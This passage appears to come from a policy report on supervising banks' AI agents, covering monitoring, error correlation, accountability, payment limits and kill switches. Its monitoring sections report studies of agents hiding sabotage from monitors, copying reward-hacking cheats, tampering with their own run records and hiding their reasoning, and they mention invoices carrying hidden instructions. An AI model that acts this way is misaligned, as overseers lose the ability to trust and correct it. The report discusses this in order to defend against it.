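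Noor aims to produce a prototype that lets supervisors check how a bank's model reaches its results, whether it is fair and how well it performs when conditions change. It combines risk analysis with methods for explaining opaque models. Many of these methods build a simpler model that imitates the complex one. For example, a supervisor could take one refused loan application, make many small changes to the applicant's income and years in business, and record how the score changes. A simple formula fitted to the results shows which details mattered most in her case. The formula is an approximation, so it can mislead if the bank's model behaves erratically.

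In workshops for the project, some supervisors and banks said they already used explanation methods, but in different ways and without a common vocabulary. Noor could give them a consistent way to test models. The bank would still be responsible for explaining its own model, and the supervisor could check the explanation independently. Noor supplies diagnostics for a person to interpret and takes no action against a bank, so it would fit comfortably within the limits Mills proposes.

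### Explaining decisions to the firms they affect

A supervisor who fines a bank or refuses it a licence must be able to defend the decision. The Cambridge centre suggests this may help explain why so few authorities use AI for licensing. A complex model may predict which applicants will cause trouble without producing a usable reason for rejecting a particular one. Once an applicant has enough capital, many of the remaining criteria are also qualitative, so an authority would struggle to define a "correct" decision to train the model on.

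Supporters can reply that the agent would only assemble the file. An official would then decide and write her own reasons, citing the applicant's weak controls rather than a risk score. This works only if she reads the evidence and not just the agent's summary. An EU court has already looked beyond a lender's formal decision to the credit score behind it, and a rejected applicant could ask a court to examine a supervisor's decision in a similar way.

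The authority should therefore keep a record of what the agent found, which documents the official opened and what she changed. Without one, it would find it hard to justify demanding such a record from a bank. Mills likewise wants the FCA's own AI to meet the standards of explainability, auditability and human oversight that the FCA expects of firms.

### Shortages of data, skills and modern systems

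An agent that compares firms needs data that is complete, recent and recorded in the same way. In the survey, 46% of authorities cited the availability and quality of data as an obstacle to adopting AI. Authorities also cited a lack of training (48%), a lack of specialist staff (47%), and technology and infrastructure (45%). The survey also found that 46% of authorities used no cloud computing.

In its contribution to the Cambridge report, the Inter-American Development Bank adds that an authority needs a workable method of supervision before it brings in AI. It also needs legal power to request detailed data on risks, because balance sheets and income statements are not enough. If an authority has no agreed way to decide which banks are risky, an agent will speed up its judgements without making them consistent.

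Banks would share the cost. Mills wants more continuous and structured reporting, which he expects to reduce one-off data requests. Small lenders may have to rebuild their systems to provide this. Mills suggests simpler interfaces and longer transitions for small firms, and a closer study of whether supervisory and firm agents can communicate widely without machine-readable data. But if large banks report daily and small ones quarterly, the FCA's agents will detect problems at small lenders later than at large ones.

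A shortage of staff is also a reason to automate, because a tool that reads routine returns frees examiners for harder work. But an authority has to pay for the data and training before it saves anything. World Bank staff found that the authorities in developing economies with more advanced uses had generally been experimenting with AI for six to eight years. An authority starting now may progress faster with today's models, but would be unwise to plan on reliable agents within a year.

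### One error at many firms

An authority's tool can miss the same problem at every bank, as in the bakery's case. An agent that misreads a common reporting format could raise the same false alarm at every firm that uses the format. Even a fairly accurate agent would produce many false alarms when serious problems are rare.

Suppose an agent checks all 35,500 firms that the FCA regulates for conduct, and 100 of them have a serious problem. The agent detects 90 of the 100 but wrongly flags 1% of the sound firms. It would raise 444 alerts, of which 354 would be false. If it contacted the flagged firms automatically, about four in five of them would have to answer questions about a problem they did not have.

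Suppose that supervisors first spend an hour on each alert, dismiss nine in ten of the false ones and keep all the real ones. The FCA would then contact about 125 firms, 90 of them with a real problem. The screening would take three people about a month. That is a modest amount of work to avoid contacting more than 300 sound firms, and the delay would matter little for most problems. Supervisors would still miss the ten problem firms that the agent did not flag, unless they also examined a sample of the unflagged firms.

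Mills sees a related danger in closer monitoring. If the FCA reacts to every small deviation its agents notice, firms may avoid reasonable risks, such as lending to people with unusual incomes. He therefore wants the FCA to consider how serious a problem must be before it acts. People should set these thresholds, because doing so means weighing the harm the FCA fails to prevent against the useful business it discourages.

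### Who checks the supervisor's agents?

FCA staff at Mills's Approver level would face the same automation bias as bank reviewers. Efficiency is Mills's first reason for the model, so managers might also reward staff for clearing cases, as a bank may reward a credit officer for clearing applications.

Authorities seem less worried than firms about losing human oversight and the ability to do work manually. In the Cambridge survey, 42% of authorities named this as a risk, compared with 55% of firms. The question covered AI in finance generally, not authorities' own tools, but an authority whose agents sort every file can lose skills in the same way.

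An authority could test its reviewers the same way a bank can, for example by planting errors for them to find. Another AI system could do part of the checking if it proves reliable enough. The authority would also need a way to detect errors that its agent shares with the banks' systems, since both may run on models from the same supplier.

The World Bank recommends that each authority set up a board-level governance framework for AI. This matters because no examiner routinely reads a supervisor's files. Courts see only the disputes that firms bring, and a firm that benefits from a missed problem will not complain.

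Supervisory agents would need particularly strong security because they could hold confidential data on thousands of firms. A dishonest firm might also hide instructions to the agent in a document it submits, so an agent that reads firms' documents should not be able to close a case or send a request by itself. In the survey, 14% of the authorities responsible for technology and cyber resilience thought their own use of AI could make that work harder, a higher share than for any other objective.

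### From an alert to an enforcement case

Suppose 20 British lenders use the same supplier's model to decide personal loans. Each receives 500 applications a month from self-employed people and normally refuses 20% of them. The supplier updates the model, and the refusal rate for this group rises to 22%.

Each lender now refuses about 110 self-employed applicants instead of 100. Chance alone would produce at least that many in about one month in seven, so no lender has much reason to investigate. Across all 20 lenders, refusals rise from 2,000 to 2,200. If the applications are independent and nothing else has changed, the probability of a rise at least that large by chance is less than one in a million. An FCA agent with data from every lender could detect the change in the first month.

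| Stage | What agents could do | Where a person must decide, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Combine the lenders' figures and flag the rise | No approval for each alert; people set the threshold beforehand because it determines which harms the FCA looks for |
| First assessment | Compare lenders that do not use the model and check when it changed | Whether to open an enquiry, because it takes staff from other cases |
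| Information request | Draft questions and identify the recipients | Whether to send them, because firms must bear the cost of answering |
| Analysis | Sort the replies, test the model and look for contradictions | Whether the refusals are unfair, because the data cannot settle what counts as a good outcome |
| Intervention | Estimate the effects of possible remedies | Whether to restrict the model, because a mistake could cut off credit at 20 lenders |
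| Enforcement | Organise the evidence and check references | Whether a firm broke the rules and what penalty it deserves, because it has a right to reasons and an appeal |

The first assessment matters because the tiny probability rules out chance but not other causes. A recession could make lenders refuse more self-employed applicants whatever model they use. If refusals rose equally at lenders with other models, the update would probably not be the cause. The agent can make this comparison, but a supervisor may know of something missing from the data, such as a tax change that has just hurt many small businesses.

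She can read the questions once, check the list of lenders and approve all 20 information requests together, much as the fraud analysts approve a rule instead of individual payments. The FCA could also give its own agents approval triggers like those the FSB recommends to firms. A reminder about an overdue return might go out automatically, while any new question or use of legal powers would need a supervisor's approval.

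The replies might show that self-employed borrowers have recently defaulted more often, so the new model could be more accurate than the old one. Or they might show that the new model treats irregular monthly income as a sign of trouble even when annual income is high. A tool like Noor could help separate these explanations by changing only the pattern of an applicant's income. The supervisor should also read some original loan files, including ones the agent did not flag, because the agent may have misread the lenders' records.

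At the intervention stage, an agent acting alone could do more harm than the update did. If it ordered all 20 lenders to stop using the model at once, those without a replacement might stop lending altogether, which would hurt far more people. Speed is most tempting at this stage because every day of delay could mean more unfair refusals, but a senior official could decide within hours, using the agent's estimates. For faster emergencies, such as a payment agent emptying accounts, the authority could agree a narrow stop procedure with banks in advance and keep someone on duty to trigger it.

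Enforcement is slower by design. Before the FCA fines a firm, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 requires it to give the firm written reasons and a chance to respond, and the firm can take the final decision to a tribunal. The decision-makers must also include someone who was not directly involved in establishing the evidence. If that person relies on a summary written by the AI agent that built the case, she is independent of the investigators but not of the agent. She would need to read the main evidence herself, including whatever the firm says the agent got wrong.

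## Can one AI system reliably monitor another?

A second AI system can read every file and payment that officials and bank employees do not have time to check. In tests, such monitors catch most faults. But different AI models tend to make the same mistakes, and monitors do much worse when someone has tried to hide a fault. A monitor may therefore protect a bank less than its test score suggests.

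### How AI monitoring works in a bank

In AI-in-the-loop oversight, software monitors an AI system and alerts people, who decide what to do. For the agent that makes 50,000 decisions a day on held payments, the monitor could be a simple statistic, such as a daily count of released payments that customers later reported as fraud. It could also be a language model that receives each case record and the bank's rules, and judges whether the agent followed them. The problems a monitor can catch depend on the data it receives.

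| What the monitor reads | A fault it could catch | A fault it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The final decision | Release of a payment to an account on the bank's fraud list | A correct release after the agent opened the wrong customer's file |
| The agent's actions, such as database queries | Queries to records that the case did not require | A permitted action taken for a bad reason |
| The agent's written reasoning | A plan to release doubtful payments to shorten the queue | A step the agent never wrote down |
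| Records the agent cannot change, such as the bank's ledger | A payment missing from the agent's own log | A harmful payment that looks ordinary |

The FSB's June draft suggests recording an agent's reasoning at each decision, the data and tools it used, and the outcome, including the agent's own interpretation of success. Recording that interpretation is useful because an agent may report a task as complete when it has only closed the case.

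The bank also has to decide what triggers an alert. It might set a limit on the error rate, watch for a change in the kind of payments the agent releases, or have a language model score how suspicious each case is. The FSB prefers banks to set such thresholds before they see the results, because a manager who has already seen a 3% error rate can easily persuade herself that it is acceptable.

The timing of a monitor's check matters as much as the threshold. A monitor that checks a payment before it is sent can hold it for a person to review, while one that reads the records overnight can only report what has already happened. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes this after-the-fact monitoring at AI companies, where separate models review transcripts of agents' work and flag suspicious activity, and people then judge each flagged case and choose a response.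 This approach would suit a bank's draft credit memos, which nobody acts on for days, better than its instant payments.

Securities regulators define human-on-the-loop oversight as an arrangement in which a system acts unless a person disapproves, according to Mondaq's *Spotlight On AI In Financial Services*. If that person looks only at the monitor's alerts, any action the monitor doesn't flag goes ahead by default, including faulty ones.

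### "AI as a judge"

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) offers its member securities regulators optional tools for examining firms' AI in its *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* (2026). The Asian Banker reports that some members are experimenting with what the toolkit calls "AI as a judge", in which one AI system assesses and oversees another's performance.

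A judge of this kind typically receives an output and a marking scheme, and returns a score with reasons. A bank could give the judge its list of fees and the 10,000 conversations its chatbot has each day, and ask which answers misquoted a fee. Staff would then read the 30 conversations with the worst scores instead of 30 chosen at random.

The experiments are at an early stage. Most IOSCO members that answered its survey do not use AI in their monitoring, and a few use it to find outliers and anomalies in data they already collect. The Asian Banker gives no results from the judges. According to Mondaq, IOSCO also worries that an agent pursuing its goal might collude with other components or systems. This concern applies directly to the judges, because a monitor is one of those components.

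### What monitors do well

An AI monitor can read all 50,000 of the payment agent's daily decisions without tiring. Suppose it catches 90% of the agent's errors and wrongly flags 1% of its correct decisions. If the agent makes five errors a day, the monitor would raise about 504 alerts a day, of which 4.5 on average would be real errors. At two minutes per alert, people would need about 17 hours to review them. Checking a random 1% of decisions would take the same time but find an average of one error every 20 days. With the monitor, the same two or three reviewers would see 90 times as many errors.

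The three reviewers would still dismiss about 111 false alerts for every real one, so they could become as inattentive as reviewers who read everything. The bank could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but it would then miss more errors. Even so, the imperfect monitor helps a great deal, and three people could not match the result without it, however well trained they were.

Some measured results are better than the 90% in this example. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) had one OpenAI model watch a more capable one for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions. So a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, at least while the stronger one writes down its reasoning. In Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and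 Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), an AI reviewer read code that other agents had written to cheat a test, and approved only one of 172 cheats.

### How the choice of test changes the score

In all these cases, the cheating model was not trying hard to deceive the monitor. A study that the UK's AISI published on 23 November shows how much that effort matters. AISI gave an agent 30 routine IT jobs and secretly added a harmful task to each, such as turning off two-factor authentication (Faisal, 2026, *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*). A monitor built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read everything the agent did and wrote.

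Thanh Niên's *Các bài kiểm tra an toàn AI Agent* reports that an AI monitor missed between 0.2% and 0.5% of successful sabotage in tests with standard attacks, but the same monitor missed 22.7% when researchers had prepared the attacks more carefully. A bank that had seen only the first result would have greatly underestimated how often the monitor misses sabotage by a careful attacker.

OpenAI has retired this monitor, and newer ones may do better. But the agent was less capable than the monitor, which should have made the monitor's job easier. The harmful tasks were also artificial, so the 22.7% is not a forecast for a bank. Most of a bank's errors will be honest mistakes that nobody has tried to conceal, so the lower figures may be a better guide to them. The higher figure is more relevant to fraud and to an agent that a criminal has taken over.

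### Errors that models share

The researchers found weaknesses in other monitors that carried over to GPT-5.4, even though they had not tuned their attacks against it. A bank that buys a second monitor to catch what the first misses should expect the two to share some weaknesses.

If a bank has two monitors that each miss 10% of faults, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same fault 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), or 10 times in every 1,000 faults. But half of each monitor's misses might come from a shared blind spot, perhaps because neither can read scanned invoices. Both monitors then miss the 50 faults in the blind spot. Each also misses 50 of the other 950, and if those misses are independent, they overlap on about 2.6 faults on average (950 × (50/950)²). Together the monitors miss about 53 faults in 1,000, or 5.3%. Adding the second monitor therefore cuts missed faults by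 a little less than half, not by the nine tenths the bank would expect if it assumed all misses were independent.

A third monitor with the same blind spot would hardly help, since it would miss the same 50 faults. Replacing the second monitor with a less accurate one that has different weaknesses would help much more. If the replacement missed 30% of faults, but independently of the first monitor, the pair would miss only 3%. A bank that buys the two monitors with the best individual scores could therefore end up with a weaker pair.

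Shared errors are common among language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and other tasks. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same developer had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers, so banks may not avoid shared errors by using more than one developer.

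A judge may also be too generous to work that resembles its own. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models scored their own summaries of news articles higher than others that people considered equally good. Training a model to recognise its own writing better also increased its preference for that writing. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges gave higher scores to other models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy.

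These studies used older models and general questions, so they do not show how large either effect would be in a bank today. Self-preference probably matters most where quality is a matter of opinion, as with a draft credit memo, and less where the monitor only checks whether a payment matches an invoice.

### Choosing a monitor's maker, data and access

A bank should therefore prefer a monitor whose underlying model comes from a different developer than the agent's. It has to check which model each product uses, because two suppliers may build on the same one. Using different developers reduces shared faults but doesn't eliminate them, so at least one check should not use a language model at all. Ordinary software that adds up an agent's payments and compares the total with the ledger has faults too, but they are unlikely to be the same ones.

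Models also differ greatly in how well they resist manipulation. The security company Gray Swan tested this by hiding instructions in the material that models read. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, these attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against one model and 94.3% against another. A monitor reads whatever the agent has read, including emails and invoices from strangers, so a hidden sentence in a fraudster's invoice, such as "this payment has already passed review", could mislead both the agent and the monitor.

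Giving a monitor separate data may matter more than having a separate developer build it. A monitor that receives only the summary of the bakery's accounts will probably miss the misread revenue, whoever built it. One that reads the original accounts might catch the error, and one that compares the summary with the bakery's tax return or card takings is more likely to. The FSB similarly considers benchmarking most helpful when the alternative result comes from different data or a different method.

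An AI agent should not be able to edit the records that its monitor reads. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents have tried to tamper with records of their own runs. The monitor should be able to read widely and hold payments but not make them, since otherwise a fault in it could cause the loss it was supposed to prevent. The monitor and the agent also have little need to exchange messages, and collusion would be harder if they could not.

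### When agents copy each other's cheating

A monitor can catch a fault without stopping it from spreading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of which worked on programming problems in teams. One of the tests that checked their code was faulty, so correct code failed it. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code to pass the faulty test.

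When agents worked alone, 7% cheated in this way. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' earlier work, labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When the AI reviewer did its job almost perfectly and rejected the cheats, 34% of the agents that saw them still copied them.

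Agents seem to treat the label partly as permission to cheat and the code partly as instructions. Adding a later note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. On the first problem, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Something similar could happen in a bank that uses agents to reconcile its accounts each night. If a faulty check requires two totals to match to the cent, one agent might invent a small balancing entry. The monitor rejects the entry but leaves it in the shared log, and by the end of the week a dozen agents are inventing their own. The bank should remove rejected work from anything other agents can read. A human manager might not think to do this, since staff usually learn from seeing a colleague's mistake corrected.

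Two other results suggest remedies. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, 12% of agents in the networks were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, earlier exposure to an accepted cheat made little difference. A bank could therefore circulate a plain warning and restart the affected agents.

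The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of them the experimenter planted the first cheat. The experiments show that copying can happen quickly, but they do not measure how often a bank's agents would be the first to cheat.

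### Why frontier models are becoming harder to monitor

Monitoring works best when an agent has to write down its plans. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out the steps, and they are better at leaving something out of their written reasoning when told to. In simulated tests, recent models also evaded monitors more often than earlier models did when the monitors could see only their actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these findings, adds that some of the changes came faster than AISI had expected.

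AISI still considers monitors useful, particularly where misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, though it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Many of a bank's routine tasks are short, so an agent may need to write out very little reasoning to complete them. In the long run, a bank should therefore rely less on reasoning text than on any other part of the record. The ledger and network logs will remain useful because they record payments regardless of what the agent writes.

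An incident at AISI shows why such ordinary records are useful. A setup mistake had made a cyber test impossible to complete, and during the test a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a conventional security alert and caused no damage.

Banks could also weaken their own monitors by accident. Baker and colleagues found that when they penalised a model in training for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention. A bank that repeatedly adjusts its agent until the alerts stop could get the same result. It would do better to correct the cause of each alert and keep some checks that it never uses to adjust the agent, so that those checks can still detect misconduct.

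### How a supervisor could test a bank's monitor

Supervisors could test the monitor by planting known faults for it to find, as a bank can with its human reviewers. Software can check thousands of them overnight. If the monitor catches 300 out of 300 planted faults, the supervisor can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of similar faults.

A monitor can score well because its test is too easy. miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* describes a test in which an agent tried to sabotage OpenAI's code. OpenAI's monitor achieved a perfect score, but the company called the task "unrealistically easy for the monitor in many ways". A supervisor's test set should therefore include honest mistakes from past incidents, faults in data that the agent and the monitor share, and faults that a skilled tester has tried to conceal. The results for each kind should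 be kept separate. If a monitor catches 99% of misread invoices but only 60% of concealed fraud, an average would hide the weaker result.

AISI built a monitor to find cheating in its own tests. It adjusted the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then scored it on cheating that people had identified by hand to estimate how much it missed. AISI treats the number of cases the monitor finds as a minimum. A bank could test its monitor the same way, but the supervisor should keep its own test cases secret, since a bank could otherwise tune its monitor to pass them.

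If the bank has two monitors, it should test both on the same faults, because separate scores don't show how many faults both miss. In the example above, each monitor scored 90%, missing 100 of 1,000 faults. If the monitors were independent, both would miss about 10 of the same faults. A count near 53 would show that they share a blind spot, and reading those 53 cases would probably show what it is.

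The test should also cover periods of financial stress. Ambey reports in *IMF urges stronger AI safeguards as India deepens financial sector adoption* that the IMF warns relying too much on automated outputs can create blind spots, especially when systems perform poorly under stress. If customers rushed to move their money and the false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 10%, the payment monitor would raise about 5,000 alerts a day, and the bank would need 24 reviewers instead of three. A supervisor could replay payments from an earlier crisis to measure the false-alarm rate under stress, and time how long staff take to stop a planted payment after the alert arrives.

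There is no common standard yet for what result is good enough. According to Inc. Russia, AISI plans to publish within weeks draft voluntary standards that cover the monitoring of frontier models, but these are for the AI industry, not banks. Until a financial standard exists, a supervisor can at least compare banks. If it runs the same secret set at 15 banks and all their monitors miss the same 20 faults, it has found a weakness the monitors share.

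## What can supervisors require when nobody can check every decision?

A bank can limit how much harm an AI agent does, and name the person who must answer for it, without anyone reading each decision. Supervisors have long expected similar arrangements for trading desks, computer systems and human staff. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely, even though recent federal guidance did not set rules. Harker ran the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from 2015 to 2025 and is now a professor at the Wharton School, according to American Banker's *Patrick T. Harker*. The argument looks strongest for payment limits and recovery tests, since an examiner can check both without understanding the model. It looks weaker where the harm is hard to measure in money, because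 OCC and FDIC examiners must tie a formal finding to a breach of law or a material financial risk.

### Making a named manager responsible

The UK's Senior Managers regime makes named individuals responsible for a firm's regulated activities and requires them to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches (Regulation Tomorrow, *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI*, 2026). A regulator has to approve each senior manager. The firm gives the regulator a statement of the manager's responsibilities and reports any material change to it. If something goes wrong, the FCA considers whether the manager took reasonable steps to stop it, according to *10 things insurance distributers SMCR*. The regulator has to prove that the manager did not, so an AI failure alone does not make the manager liable.

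A case from before AI agents suggests how personal liability could apply to technology that a manager cannot check personally. In April 2018 TSB, a British retail bank, moved its customers to a new computer platform run by a sister company. The platform failed, many customers could not reach their accounts, and normal service did not return until December. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure the bank managed that supplier properly. His failings included not getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready, although the bank had a letter from it on the subject. Nobody expected him to read the platform's code himself. The fine came five years after the failure, so personal liability does little to limit damage as it happens.

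For an AI agent, reasonable steps could likewise be decisions the manager is able to make. Suppose a bank's head of payments is responsible for an agent that sends £400,000 to a fraudster. She may never find out why the agent accepted the fraudster's invoice, but she should still be able to show who set the agent's payment limit, who tested the agent, and what she did after it nearly paid a false invoice in the spring. In its briefing on the Mills Review, Skadden advises firms to document what the person overseeing a system has to do, when they can intervene and how they escalate a problem, because simply asserting that someone is in the loop is unlikely to satisfy the regime.

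The Mills Review found that the regime still works well while AI assists or advises people. It expects difficulties once AI prepares actions for a person to approve, or acts while a person only monitors it. If a model is opaque or its behaviour drifts after launch, it could be hard to identify the manager who is really responsible and to prove that she took reasonable steps. Even so, the review wants firms and individuals to remain accountable where parts of a model's behaviour "sit outside their direct control" (quoted in Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*). Mills proposes no new senior management roles, but suggests clearer FCA guidance on reasonable steps and better tools for testing AI.

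The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, also wants clearer definitions of "reasonable steps" and "meaningful oversight", according to Brusnahan's *CFA Institute calls for greater clarity from FCA's AI approach*. A detailed definition would make the manager's position more predictable, but it could also encourage her to complete only the listed steps, even when she has reason to think the agent is unsafe. Worked examples would probably help more than a fixed list, since the right steps differ between an agent that pays suppliers and one that answers complaints.

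Liability can still influence a manager who does not understand the model, because she can take steps that she does understand, such as capping the agent's payments, paying for an outside test or refusing to launch it. Liability achieves much less if she has no such option, for example because a supplier can change the model without notice. Punishing her would then not make another failure less likely, and the threat of punishment might drive capable people away from the job.

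Regulators and firms disagree about who should answer for the harm. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 38% of regulators but only 18% of industry respondents said the regulated firm should. Both groups have an interest in the answer. A financial regulator can act against a bank more easily than against a software company outside its remit, and a bank would like its supplier to share the cost. But the bank decides whether to use the agent and how much money it can access, which is a good reason to hold the bank responsible first. The bank can then try to recover some of the cost from its supplier. Under the OCC's framework, examiners check whether supplier contracts settle who pays for harm, according to PYMNTS.

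Responsibility can also pass to customers. Since 24 November, Wells Fargo's terms have said that if a customer gives her own AI agent access to her account, she has authorised every transaction the agent starts. FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* reports that Treasury nominee Rebekah Jurata took no definite position when asked in the Senate who should be responsible for an unauthorised transfer by a rogue agent. Wells Fargo's terms give customers a reason to choose their agents carefully. They also put the loss on the person least able to test the agent, and weaken the bank's incentive to detect the agent's mistakes.

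The UK regime burdens firms even when nothing goes wrong, because they must seek approvals, keep records of responsibilities up to date and gather evidence of managers' decisions. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* aims to halve the regulatory burden of the wider regime while keeping individual accountability robust. Cutting routine forms would probably do little harm, but losing the records of who approved an agent's limits would make the regime much less useful for AI.

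### Limiting what an agent may do

The FSB's June draft recommends giving agents, and any sub-agents they create, only the minimum permissions they need. For example, an agent that pays suppliers has to read invoices and propose payments, but it doesn't need to change a supplier's bank details. If it could also change those details, a fraudster who deceived it once could redirect every later payment to that supplier. The draft also describes access controls that grant or withdraw permissions in real time, so an agent could have access to a customer's file only while it worked on that customer's case.

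An agent needs its own identity for such limits to work. Hunton's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* points out that an agent using a customer's password looks exactly like the customer to the bank's systems. It has all her permissions, no limits of its own and no separate record of its actions. In October, JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup said they would not let outside agents log in this way, though both still allow some services to read account data with the customer's consent. Charles Schwab's chief executive said that 10 to 20 times a week the firm was blocking unauthorised agents that tried to move clients' money.

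Schwab's figure is some evidence that a bank can enforce a limit on agents in live use. It doesn't measure how much harm the limit prevents, because many of the blocked agents may have been doing what the customer wanted. Banks also have a commercial motive to block agents, which could automatically move savings to accounts that pay more interest. Hunton cites an estimate that this might cost banks $47 billion a year.

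Tight permissions slow the agent down. If it has to stop whenever it lacks access to a file, staff will be tempted to give it access to the whole folder, and after a year of such exceptions its permissions may be very different from the ones the bank tested. The FSB's draft therefore suggests monitoring which tools and records an agent uses. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can both read customers' messages and send email outside the bank could leak those messages.

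Having two people approve large payments, as the FSB draft suggests, takes staff time. If the agent proposes 600 payments a day and 30 of them exceed £10,000, two people could each spend ten minutes on every large payment, which would take ten staff hours a day in total. That is much better than spending 48 seconds on each of the 600, although smaller payments would go through without individual review. The risk-based triggers in the final FSB text could send some of those to a person too.

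Two approvers provide less protection than they seem to if both rely on the same misleading information. In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent them almost $900 million of its own money. Three people had approved the transaction, all wrongly believing they had set the software to keep the loan's principal inside the bank. A fourth person looking at the same screen might well have made the same mistake. It would have been more useful to show one approver the total about to leave the bank, which was more than 100 times what it should have been.

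### Stopping an agent and replacing its work

A kill switch can stop only some of what an AI system does. The FSB's draft describes mechanisms that range from complete shutdown to a gradual return from autonomous to human operation. A bank could first stop an AI agent's payments to new suppliers, then all its payments above £1,000, and finally the whole agent. Managers are more willing to act on an early warning when they can take a partial step, because a false alarm then has smaller consequences.

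Knight Capital's losses in 2012 show what can happen when a trading firm lacks adequate limits or a rehearsed way to stop its system. A faulty software installation made the US firm's system send out millions of orders while trying to fill 212 from customers, and Knight lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that the firm lacked adequate controls to block orders beyond its financial limits and adequate written procedures for responding to such an incident. Staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the servers where it was working properly. The software was an ordinary trading program and needed no intelligence to cause these losses, which supports the OCC's decision to base its tiers partly on what a system can do.

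Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause problems. If it has taken money from one account but not yet credited another, staff need to know which step it reached. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* says that banks should consider keeping records good enough to reconstruct important AI actions and having procedures to reverse harmful ones. A bank will not learn whether its records are adequate if it tests its kill switch only on an idle agent.

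The bank must then do the agent's work some other way. If 20 people stand in for the agent that decides 50,000 held payments a day, and each can decide 210, they will handle 4,200, or about 8% of the total. The bank's list of priority cases might start with wages, house purchases and payments to hospitals. Older software may be a better fallback for the rest. It could release small payments to established payees under fixed rules and leave the others on hold.

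Keeping that software ready and having staff practise work they rarely do both cost money, so a bank may be tempted to cut them in a quiet year. Supervisors can counter this by asking the bank to run for a morning without the agent and report how many payments it completed. The exercise would also show whether the managers authorised to use the switch can be reached at seven o'clock.

### Calculating the largest loss

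Payment limits and shutdown work together, and a bank can estimate how much money they leave at risk. Suppose an agent at a London bank may move at most £200,000 an hour. Staff need two hours to detect that it is paying the wrong people and half an hour to shut it down. In the worst case, every payment in that time is wrong and the bank recovers none of the money:

Maximum loss = hourly limit × (detection time + shutdown time)

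£200,000 × (2 + 0.5) = £500,000

The manager only has to know three numbers, all of which the bank can test. Nobody has to predict what the agent will do wrong or understand why. The calculation also shows where an improvement would help most.

| Arrangement | Maximum loss |
|---|---|
| Original limits and times | £500,000 |
| Shutdown takes 15 minutes | £450,000 |
| Detection takes one hour | £300,000 |
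| Limit is £100,000 an hour | £250,000 |
| Fault starts at 6 pm and staff detect it at 8 am | £2.9 million |

Halving the detection time saves £200,000, four times as much as halving the shutdown time. But the biggest danger is leaving the agent unattended overnight. The bank could employ someone to watch it, or cut the limit to £20,000 an hour outside working hours, which would reduce the overnight loss to £290,000.

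The £500,000 figure is correct only if the limit also spreads payments evenly within each hour. If the agent can spend its whole allowance in a few seconds and the allowance resets on the hour, a fault that begins at 9:59 could use four allowances by 12:29, for a loss of £800,000. A rolling limit, which counts payments over the previous 60 minutes, would reduce the maximum loss to £600,000, because the agent could use only three allowances in two and a half hours. The bank could prevent bursts by allowing only £3,333 a minute, but the agent could then never pay a £10,000 invoice in a single payment. Most banks would probably prefer the rolling limit, and they should report the maximum loss as £600,000.

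All the agents that can access the money must also share one limit. Ten agents with separate limits of £200,000 an hour could lose £5 million in the same two and a half hours. As with approval triggers, the payment system, not the agent, has to enforce the limit.

A lower limit causes longer delays for the bank. If £350,000 of invoices arrive every hour of an eight-hour day at the end of the month, the agent can pay only £1.6 million of the £2.8 million due, and the rest will take another six hours. A manager could raise the limit for the day, but fraudsters could anticipate this and time their attempts for the end of the month. She might instead approve the largest invoices separately and leave the agent's limit unchanged.

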